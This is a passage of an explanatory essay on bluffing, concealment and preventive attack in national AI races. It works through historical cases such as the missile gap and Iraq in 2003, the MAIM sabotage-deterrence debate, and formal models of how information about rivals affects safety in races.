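The American reaction left Khrushchev worse off. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The build-up continued under Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's inferiority in strategic weapons.

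The bluff was only one cause of the build-up. The Soviet tests were real, and the Air Force had a budget to defend. An executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of the government's defence policy, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Kennedy's government also continued the build-up after learning that the gap did not exist.

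Khrushchev's boasts persuaded Americans, although Fearon's result on cheap talk suggests that Americans would ignore them. They were persuasive because they came after achievements that a weak state could not have faked. The United States could also respond to a rival it believed was strong by building more weapons instead of making concessions, an option that A lacks in the simple bargaining example.

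### South Africa's hidden bombs

South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs, beginning in the late 1970s. In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from the United States and other governments made South Africa abandon the test. Foreign governments continued to suspect that it had a weapons programme.

The South African government then adopted a policy of deliberate ambiguity, neither confirming nor denying that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it planned to tell Western governments about the bombs in private, hoping they would intervene. If that failed, it would announce the bombs publicly or test one. It never took either step. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme and had the bombs dismantled before revealing their existence to parliament in March 1993.

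None of South Africa's neighbours began a nuclear programme in response to its secret one. This fits the idea that a hidden capability is less likely than a boast to provoke a race, but the evidence is weak because few of those neighbours could have built a bomb, and the Soviet Union already had thousands. Khrushchev, by contrast, was boasting to the United States, a rich rival that could afford to respond.

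Ambiguity was also dangerous. South African troops fought Cuban and Angolan forces in Angola in 1987–88. If those forces had then threatened South Africa itself, their commanders would have had to guess whether the country could respond with a nuclear weapon.

### What could prove that an AI project is strong?

A costly signal is an act that a weaker party would lose too much by imitating. Suppose A and B share the gains from peace equally, so that B gets 60 if A thinks it is strong and 30 if A thinks it is weak. A weak B would give up as much as 30 to pass as strong, but a strong B would give up at most 10 to prove its strength, because it can get 50 by fighting. The signal is therefore convincing and worth sending only if a weak B would lose more than 30 by sending it and a strong B would lose less than 10.

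Building an enormous data centre shows that a developer has money and chips, but it does not meet this test as a signal of good algorithms, since it costs a developer with poor ones just as much. Solving a very difficult problem is better evidence, but only if the audience knows how the developer did it. Suppose a weak system has a 1 per cent chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt. If its owner makes 300 attempts, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and the owner could publish only that. The owner could also secretly use human help or a rival's model.

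A rival could prevent most of this by choosing new problems itself and allowing one attempt at each. A system that solves 90 per cent of such problems would get three out of three right 73 per cent of the time, while one that solves 1 per cent would do so one time in a million. The rival would also have to make sure that nobody was helping the system.

Even an honest test can help the rival, which might train its own models on the system's answers or discover weaknesses to attack. A strong developer might therefore refuse the test, for the same reason that B keeps its software flaw to itself. It could instead publish a result that others can check without access to the system, such as a computer-verified mathematical proof. Checking it would establish that the result is correct, but not how much human help or computing power it took.

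AI progress is also easier to hide than a missile force. Soviet missiles needed large launch sites, and American radar and radio receivers tracked test flights that crossed thousands of kilometres. CIA scientists could use the data to estimate the size and weight of a missile they had never seen. A developer can test an AI model inside an ordinary data centre, and the building looks the same from above whether the test succeeds or fails. Even satellite photographs of every data centre in a country could not settle a dispute about its AI the way they settled the dispute about the missile gap.

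### Has anyone bluffed about AI?

A failed prediction is a bluff only if the person who made it knew it was wrong. But several AI companies have presented their systems in misleading ways. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to respond immediately to speech and moving pictures. Google had actually given the model still images and written prompts, and had shortened the delays. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 model on a public comparison site, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released.

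Both cases were only partly bluffs, because the companies had capable models and disclosed some of the relevant details. Like Khrushchev, they exaggerated a real achievement, which is easier than inventing one. They were also probably speaking mainly to customers and investors, though rival companies and governments could see the claims.

Clear cases of governments bluffing about their most advanced AI are harder to find. Governments may have had little to gain from bluffing while companies produce the leading models and release many of them for anyone to test. Or some may have bluffed without being caught. The United States needed a well-placed spy and a new kind of satellite to expose Khrushchev's bluff, more than two years after he claimed to be mass-producing missiles.

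Concealment is just as hard to establish. When Alexandr Wang said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 restricted chips, he implied that the company was hiding them to protect itself from American export controls. DeepSeek would have had a good reason to hide such chips, but that is not evidence that it did.

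## Attacking on a mistaken estimate

A government that suspects its rival of hiding a dangerous AI project can attack the project or wait and risk being too late. Either choice can be a miscalculation. Which looks better depends on how reliable the evidence is and how much the government expects to lose if the rival succeeds.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is about to complete a dangerous AI system. The government's intelligence agency then raises an alarm. The agency raises one in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real, and in 10 per cent of cases where the rival is doing something harmless.

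Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 50, and the agency would raise an alarm in 40 of those. It would also raise an alarm in 95 of the 950 harmless situations. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be right, so after an alarm the government should put the chance of real danger at about 30 per cent. Most alarms are false, even though the agency is fairly good at its job, because harmless projects are much more common than dangerous ones.

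If the agency gives no warning about a project, the chance that the project is dangerous falls to about 1 per cent, but the agency would still miss 10 of the 50 dangerous projects.

A second alarm from an independent and equally reliable source would raise the government's estimate from 30 to 77 per cent. If both alarms came from the same spy, the second would add nothing. Many real cases lie in between. If half of all second reports repeat the first, two alarms justify an estimate of only 41 per cent, and a government that thinks they are independent will be far too confident.

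### When an attack seems worth its cost

Suppose the government would lose 20 by attacking and would have an even chance of averting a loss of 100. The attack saves 50 on average if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the government puts the chance of real danger above 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the government's assumptions.

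| Assumptions | Cost of attacking | Chance that the attack works | Loss if the rival succeeds | Belief needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 50% | 100 | 40% |
| Higher stakes | 20 | 50% | 200 | 20% |
| Extreme stakes | 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 4% |
| Lower stakes | 20 | 50% | 30 | Never worthwhile |
| Less effective attack | 20 | 25% | 100 | 80% |
| Cheap, weak sabotage | 2 | 10% | 100 | 20% |

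After one alarm, the government's estimate is 30 per cent. At that estimate, a government that expects to lose 100 will wait, but one that expects to lose 200 will attack, even if the alarm is false.

Attacking after every alarm can look sensible even when most of the attacks are mistakes. With a possible loss of 200, the attacker would lose 2,700 in total from the 135 attacks and avert losses of 4,000. But 95 of the attacks would hit harmless projects, and the calculation leaves out the harm to those rivals.

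The government could also wait for a second, independent report and attack only if that raises an alarm too. With a possible loss of 200, attacking at once is worth about 10 on average, while waiting is worth about 18. Waiting is better unless a dangerous project has more than about a one-in-three chance of being finished before the second report arrives. Mistaken attacks are therefore more likely when a government believes it has very little time.

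### When the rival can respond to the threat

The discussion so far has treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a rival that fears an attack may decide not to start a dangerous project. Debs and Monteiro study this in a formal model. If a state can see its rival's military investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from arming and peace holds. If it cannot, the rival may try to finish a weapon unnoticed, and the state may attack without conclusive evidence. They find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming.

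The example above shows why. If the government attacked after every alarm, the rival might not build anything dangerous, and every alarm would be false. If the government never attacked, the rival would go ahead. In equilibrium, the rival builds just often enough that the probability of an alarm being real equals the government's threshold for attacking. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the rival builds about 8 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of attacks hit harmless projects. If attacks were certain to work, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. The rival would then build only 3 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of attacks would be mistakes.

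Muhammet Bas and the political scientist Andrew Coe examine a similar problem that develops over time. In their model, a state receives imperfect evidence about the progress of a rival's nuclear programme. It can tolerate the programme while a weapon seems distant, but has more reason to attack once it believes the rival is close. The state may therefore start an unnecessary war if it overestimates the rival's progress, or let the rival finish a weapon if it underestimates that progress.

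### Iraq in 2003

The American decision to invade Iraq shows how these errors can build on one another. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much more advanced than Western intelligence had thought. This made later reports of a hidden programme easier to believe. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made American leaders fear greater losses. A year later Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, argued against waiting for certainty, saying "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud."

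In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of their evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

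Some of the alarms also shared a source. American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports about biological weapons from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. A few other sources seemed to support him, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already judged one of them a fabricator. Saddam Hussein did not want to look weak to Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about his weapons.

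The United States could have waited for better evidence. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Even by the American estimate, Iraq was years from a bomb unless it obtained nuclear material from abroad, so it was unlikely to finish one during a few more months of inspections.

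Uncertainty can therefore better explain why American leaders considered an attack than why they attacked when they did. Some officials had wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, which may have influenced how they read the evidence. The political scientist David Lake also argues that biased judgement on both sides played a large part in the war. A threshold will not stop a government that has already decided to attack, however carefully its analysts estimate the odds.

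### When each side fears the other's strike

A government may also attack because it expects its rival to attack first. After one alarm, a government that stands to lose 100 expects to lose 30 if it waits. If it attacks, it expects to lose 35: 20 from the attack itself and 15 from the chance that the danger is real and the attack fails. So it waits. But suppose the rival might strike first and do 25 in damage, which the government could prevent by attacking now. If the government thinks the chance of such a strike is above 20 per cent, it does better to attack.

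If the rival is in the same position, each side might attack only because it expects the other to, like the two pessimistic countries in Fey and Ramsay's example. The attack would be preemptive, even though fears about future AI systems caused it.

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes how such a spiral could develop in a race for superintelligence. Leaders might reason that if their rival thinks they are close to building it, the rival will attack, so they have to attack first. A government could reach this conclusion even if it knew its own project was harmless, because it feared that its rival had misread the project.

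The spiral requires that striking first would protect the attacker. Damaging a rival's data centres would slow its AI research, but might not stop it from sabotaging the attacker's data centres in return. The spiral is therefore less likely than it would be between two countries that could each disarm the other. Preemptive wars are also rare, which is another reason to doubt that the spiral would occur.

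Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, even if AGI made it more likely to succeed. He worries more about an intense crisis or the start of a war, when each side might attack because it fears the other is about to. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had not caused the war.

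### The case for threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, expect governments to sabotage rival projects that frighten them, using methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They hope the threat alone will deter any bid for AI dominance.

Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal assumes superintelligence could let its owner attack any adversary, even a nuclear-armed one, without fear of reprisal. It also assumes that China would rather risk war than be dominated by the United States. These assumptions correspond to extreme stakes in the table. With a possible loss of 1,000, the threshold is 4 per cent, below the 5 per cent chance of danger that the government saw before any alarm. The government would therefore attack unless its intelligence agency gave it a reason not to.

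A policy like MAIM therefore depends heavily on being able to recognise harmless projects. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line that would trigger sabotage if a rival crossed it. In this process, which the proposers call an "intelligence recursion", large numbers of AI systems would design their successors without human researchers.

Arnold doubts that governments could observe one another's progress well enough. Counts of chips and data centres reveal little about algorithms, and they are poor checks on each other because both can rise for the same reason. If China were only preparing a national cloud computing service, reports of new chips, new data centres and higher electricity use might all seem to confirm a secret project.

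AI research is also spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States that are developing frontier models, some with several sites. If each of 12 harmless laboratories independently had a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72 per cent. A government watching all of them would therefore need a much lower false alarm rate per laboratory than one watching a single project.

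Arnold also fears that progress could be too fast for a government to check an alarm before acting on it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems reach superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Intelligence agencies could spy more closely to get better information, but this could itself cause a confrontation, because a rival would have trouble telling whether a spy wanted to check its progress or steal its methods.

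### Objections to red lines and sabotage

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether a government could recognise the moment to attack. AI systems can take over research gradually, with no single step large enough to justify sabotage. A model trained to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after its main training.

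These difficulties would make an alarm much less informative. If an alarm sounded in 80 per cent of dangerous cases but also in 40 per cent of harmless ones, it would only raise the government's estimate from 5 per cent to about 10. A government that still treated it as strong evidence would greatly overestimate the danger.

MAIM's proposers suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail and carry a greater risk of war.

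The essay also argues that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could go back to an earlier one. In the tabletop exercises the essay draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

If sabotage is this weak, an expensive attack is rarely worthwhile, but a cheap one can be. In the table, an operation that costs 2 and has only a 10 per cent chance of success has the same threshold as an attack that costs ten times as much and has an even chance of averting a loss of 200. Governments that act on a false alarm may therefore be most likely to choose something small and deniable. Mueller warns that such actions are harder to deter than a large attack, and that a small conflict can grow into a major war.

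Leaders could easily leave that risk out of their calculations. Suppose an attacker normally loses only 2 from sabotage, but has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war in which it would lose another 500. The average loss then rises from 2 to 7, and the threshold for attacking rises from 20 to 70 per cent. One alarm that seemed to justify an attack would no longer do so.

Michael Mazarr and two other RAND researchers also object that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a threat to do so is therefore not credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues fear that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

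### Would the danger exist without MAIM?

MAIM's defenders reply that much of this criticism applies to any race for superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too early or by mistake, but argue that governments would face the same temptation without MAIM. They would rather have states prepare for it by agreeing on how to communicate, inspect projects and try limited measures before more serious ones.

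They also think governments would have time to respond, because in most projections automated research takes months or years to lead to superintelligence. If so, a government could usually wait for a second report. Wrongly believing that only days remained could be as dangerous as being wrong about what the rival had built.

In their view, red lines need not be precise. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive. But a rival can avoid attacking an electricity grid more easily than it can avoid making its AI systems gradually better at research. If it cannot tell which improvements will provoke sabotage, it may cross the line without meaning to, or hide harmless improvements.

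Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create poor visibility, but MAIM could still change how governments respond to an alarm. They expect diplomatic norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence as officials come to understand the danger. Sabotage would then do less political damage to the government that carried it out, so governments would be more willing to attack, and more false alarms would end in an attack.

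Their proposal for limited early measures has a related weakness. They argue that if a rival responds to sabotage by protecting its projects more heavily and refusing to negotiate, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a rival with a harmless project would also want to protect it from further sabotage. Suppose rivals would add protection to 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 60 per cent of harmless ones after sabotage. A government that saw a 30 per cent chance that a project was dangerous should then raise its estimate to only 39 per cent when the rival added protection.

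MIRI instead proposes setting red lines much earlier, on advanced chip factories or the large concentrations of computing power that frontier AI needs. Outsiders can observe these more easily than automated research. A government would have fewer secret achievements to guess about, but the limits would also stop or delay useful AI projects that posed no threat.

### How likely is an attack?

No war has been fought over AI, so researchers estimate the risk by comparing the pressures for and against attacking. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of factors that affect these pressures. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of the same study, applies the framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low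 in absolute terms. Unexpectedly, it also finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

A state with AGI might be more willing to attack its rivals because it would expect an attack to work better and bring smaller losses. If so, it could still misjudge the danger after winning the race, because it would have to guess whether its rivals were about to catch up. It might attack one that was still years behind.

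Leaders' expectations of AGI also affect the risk. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reads the RAND study as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because officials need to know how much AI could change the world, but convincing them may make them more willing to attack. Mueller recommends that a leading country avoid overselling AGI's military potential to a worried rival. He admits that governments have less influence over these beliefs than AI companies, which attract investment by making large claims.

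### Nuclear weapons and the stakes of losing

Fearon gives a strong reason to think that losing the race would be less disastrous than MAIM's proposers suppose. To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, or build an almost perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely, because either would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The rival could also hide more of its weapons, add decoys or find other delivery methods.

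Fearon uses North Korea as an example of the protection a small nuclear force can give. Its population is 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. He expects a country without AGI to keep similar protection against one that has it, though the country without AGI might still lose a great deal economically, and some territory that it valued less.

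If the loss in the table were 30 instead of 100, an attack would never be worthwhile, even if the government were certain that the rival would succeed. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival could also lead to much greater losses. An alarm about the rival's AI project would then be a reason to prepare for competition but not for war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS essay, Oscar Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, partly because American projects are not secure enough to keep it out. He also reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Such scepticism would make a preventive attack less likely, but it could also lead China to miss a real advance. A breakthrough might also catch China unawares, though Delaney would find this surprising because progress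 has been fairly steady so far.

These arguments restrain leaders only if leaders accept them, as Mueller's point about beliefs implies. Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike if it thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. A frightened government could make this mistake even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do.

### Can doubt prevent an attack?

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* acknowledges that not knowing what AGI could do may make leaders more afraid and strengthen the pressure for preventive action. But it may instead discourage them from taking a great risk when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

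The essay *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that doubt can keep a rival from attacking. In its starting case, a government sees a 5 per cent chance that the other side's project is dangerous and attacks only if its estimate rises above 40 per cent. Evidence would have to be almost 13 times as likely to come from a dangerous project as from a harmless one to raise the estimate that far. A single alarm is only eight times as likely to come from a dangerous project, so the government waits.

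But a government that already put the chance of danger at 45 per cent would attack unless it found reassuring evidence. Ambiguity could then lead to war, as it did in Iraq. A country that hopes to be safe by keeping its rival unsure therefore needs to know how suspicious the rival already is, which may be as hard to discover as the state of the rival's AI.

Doubt about whether an attack would work discourages attack more reliably, because a lower chance of success always raises the threshold for attacking. Fearon suggests that better cyberattacks could have this effect. If each side suspected that the other had got into its military networks, neither could be confident that a complicated operation would go as planned. He calls this a possible "mild force for peace", but warns that the effect might disappear if only one side could find and remove the other's hidden access.

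Mazarr thinks the fear of sudden defeat is probably exaggerated. He expects superintelligence to develop through many small steps and arrive at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to attack or submit. He sees little sign that leaders in either country now expect such a moment, though he accepts that this could change.

One proposed alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) combines promises not to attack with measures that would help a country withstand an attack or a rival's sudden progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country has less reason to attack on weak evidence if it has less to lose from a rival's success, and its rival has less reason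 to attack it if it can recover quickly from sabotage.

Neither effect requires better knowledge of the other side's progress, a considerable advantage because that knowledge is so hard to get. But protection and spare capacity are expensive, and Mueller expects private companies to resist measures that slow their work. A rival might also take heavy protection around a data centre as a sign that its owner is hiding something.

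## Whether knowing the rival's position makes a race safer

A developer that knows its rival is far behind can take the time to test its systems thoroughly. If it learns that the rival is close, it may cut the tests short. Better information could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, and researchers have built formal models of when each happens. Most of these models leave out bargaining and attack. The danger they cover is that the winner loses control of its own technology because it hurried.

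### A race that the best performer always wins

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is x − s, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

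A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the team loses because its rival won instead. The examples below use an enmity of 0.9, so a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to a team, which makes losing almost as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The team that is behind can win only by undercutting the leader's safety level by more than the gap between them. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which its rival gains nothing by undercutting. That level is the gap divided by η, capped at 1 (full safety). With a gap of 0.45 and η at 0.9, the leader chooses 0.5. The rival then gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 by losing and could win only with a safety level below 0.05, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the rival could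 have won with a safety level of almost 0.15, which is better than the 0.06 it would get by losing.

If capabilities are private, each team knows its own and knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of x ÷ (1 + η), up to a limit of 1, where x is its capability and η is the level of enmity. Cutting safety slightly lets a team beat a few more rivals, but adds risk in every race it would have won anyway. A weak team would win few races, so it has little to lose and cuts safety the most. At an enmity of 0.9, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.26, while a team with a capability of 1.9 or more chooses full safety.

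Knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous or safer. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4. If they know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.11 and the risk of disaster is 89 per cent. If each knows only its own, both are strong enough to choose full safety. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.1. If the teams know each other's capability, the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses 0.53 and runs a 47 per cent risk. It could have chosen 0.95 and still won, so nearly all of that risk comes from miscalculation.

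The next table averages over all possible pairs of teams. Giving up all safety improves a team's performance by 1, so when the maximum capability is 3, capability usually matters more than giving up safety.

| Capabilities range from 0 to | Risk if teams know no capabilities, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
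| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 6 | 0% | 3% | 14% |

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from races between close rivals. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, the gap between two teams is below 0.9 in 51 per cent of races, and the average risk in those races is 53 per cent. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from races won by weak teams. A winner takes a risk only if its capability is below 1.9, which means that its rival's is too. This happens in 40 per cent of races, and the average risk in them is 33 per cent. Doubling the range to 6 roughly halves the chance that two teams are close, but cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter of what it was.

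When capabilities range from 0 to 1, no team is strong enough to choose full safety without knowing its rival's position, so public information is slightly safer. Setting the formulas for the two risks equal shows that public information is more dangerous once the top of the range exceeds about 1.44. Lower enmity raises this threshold, to about 1.67 at an enmity of 0.5. At that enmity, with capabilities from 0 to 1, the risk is 42 per cent if capabilities are public and 56 per cent if they are private.

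Armstrong and colleagues call their result the "curse of too much information", because the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. They thought real teams were close to this situation in 2013, when nobody knew which line of research would lead to advanced AI. Today's leading developers can test their own models, so the comparison between private and public information now matters more. More competitors can also increase the danger. With five teams, a range of 0 to 3 and an enmity of 0.9, the risk is 51 per cent with public information and 46 per cent with private.

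### When luck can decide the winner

In the original model, the smallest advantage in performance guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If two states have performances k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 95 per cent if m is 30. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original.

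Luck makes it less tempting to cut corners against a close rival. For two states that know they are exactly level, the equations give an equilibrium safety level of 2 ÷ (mη), up to a limit of 1. At an enmity (η) of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 89 per cent if m is 20, 63 per cent if m is 6 and 26 per cent if m is 3. The risk is zero if m is below about 2.2, because the extra chance of winning is no longer worth any risk of an accident.

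Luck affects the result less when information is private, because the winner is usually well ahead of the loser and a little more randomness rarely changes who wins. The risk therefore drops faster with public information as decisiveness (m) falls. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer once m is below about 6. This capability range is almost exactly the one at which the two risks are equal in a fully decisive race, so the crossing point could be quite different for another range.

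Nobody has measured decisiveness (m) for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long a bomb would take, and they spent far more on building one first. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry even if decisiveness had stayed the same.

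The commercial AI race does not look very decisive so far, since companies that lose first place often regain it within months. This favours openness about capabilities. That could change if AI systems took over AI research and a small lead began to grow by itself. Developers might also cut corners on safety just because they believed this was about to happen, so exaggerated claims of rapid progress could do harm even if every developer knew its rivals' exact positions.

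Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This is realistic for AI, because a company in second place can still release a dangerous model. At high enmity, the risk then rises whatever the states know about each other. Each state's precautions slow only that state, but the benefit is shared with its rivals.

The paper compares its predictions with four historical cases. In the space race, the rivals were close and the Soviet Union showed its progress openly, and the United States hurried to revive its delayed satellite programme. Argentina and Brazil know how far they are behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up. During the missile gap, the United States wrongly thought it was behind. South Africa built nuclear bombs in secret, and its advance set off no race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it,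 because there is only one for each combination of size of gap and information about it, and each has other explanations. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, had good reasons to avoid nuclear weapons besides being behind.

### When the estimate is wrong

In the private-information case, neither side knows its rival's capability, but both know the true odds of every possibility. A government estimating a foreign AI project's capability does not know these odds. It may be confident in a badly wrong estimate, a possibility that neither model includes.

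Suppose the fully decisive race is changed so that the leader can be wrong about its rival's capability. The leader has a capability of 2 and the rival has 0.5. If the leader knew this, it would choose full safety. If it wrongly believes that the rival has 1.8, it thinks its lead is only 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.22. It still wins easily, but with a 78 per cent chance of disaster that full safety would have avoided.

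Now suppose the rival really does have 1.8 and the leader believes it has 0.5. The leader chooses full safety, which brings its performance down to 1. A rival that sees this mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The risk of disaster is then about 20 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if both had known the truth. In this example, an overestimate endangers everyone, while an underestimate mainly hurts the side that makes it. A developer that thinks only of its own position therefore has more reason to guard against underestimates.

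The assumption of a single prize also exaggerates the pressure on developers. A company that comes second can still sell its models, and a country that comes second can still use the technology, so enmity may be well below 0.9. The race also doesn't have to end when somebody wins, because the loser may go on to build its own system, with its own risk of an accident.

Perhaps the most important omission is that the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers can slow down, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

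### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

If developers can respond to each other, information also lets each one check whether its rivals are still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can race, pause or "pace", which means advance only as fast as safety research does. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

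If the risk is low, the companies race, because keeping to a safe pace costs more in lost profits than it saves. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace without any agreement. At intermediate levels, each company will do so if it expects its rival to, and the threat of a race keeps both from cheating. But racing is also an equilibrium at these levels, so two companies that expect each other to race will do so, even though both would prefer not to.

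The threat of a race deters cheating less if the cheating stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a company sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, some time after building them. Suppose safety research supports development at half of full speed and the delay is six months. A company that secretly raced would do six months of full-speed work before its rival noticed, while the rival did the equivalent of three, so it would gain a three-month lead. With a two-month delay, the lead would be only one month. Pacing fails at low risk and works at high enough risk, whatever the delay. At intermediate risk, it is possible only if the delay is below some limit.

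If outsiders learn about a company's progress mainly from its public models, a pause in releases, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, makes it harder for rivals to tell whether the company is also slowing its research. The company would have to show them in some other way.

Stopping for good is harder to coordinate than slowing down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each finds out quickly when the other has stopped, both stop before the technology becomes too dangerous. If each finds out slowly, a company that stops may stay behind for a long time before its rival stops too, so there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

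Faster detection does not always help, because it reduces the risk of waiting for the other company to stop first. If each company suspects that its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop, but trust is moderate and detection is slow, both may stop immediately because waiting for proof would take too long. Somewhat faster detection may lead each to wait for the other instead. Fudenberg and Koh find that detection has to become faster still before immediate stopping is an equilibrium again. A small improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than no improvement.

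*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies release systems too early when being first is a big advantage, but may delay if they can learn from what happens to others. If so, seeing how a rival's system performs could slow a race, at least among companies that don't need to be first.

### Monitoring close to the finish

Monitoring may become less helpful as the rivals approach AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a "suicide region" in which two players rush to deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by doing so.

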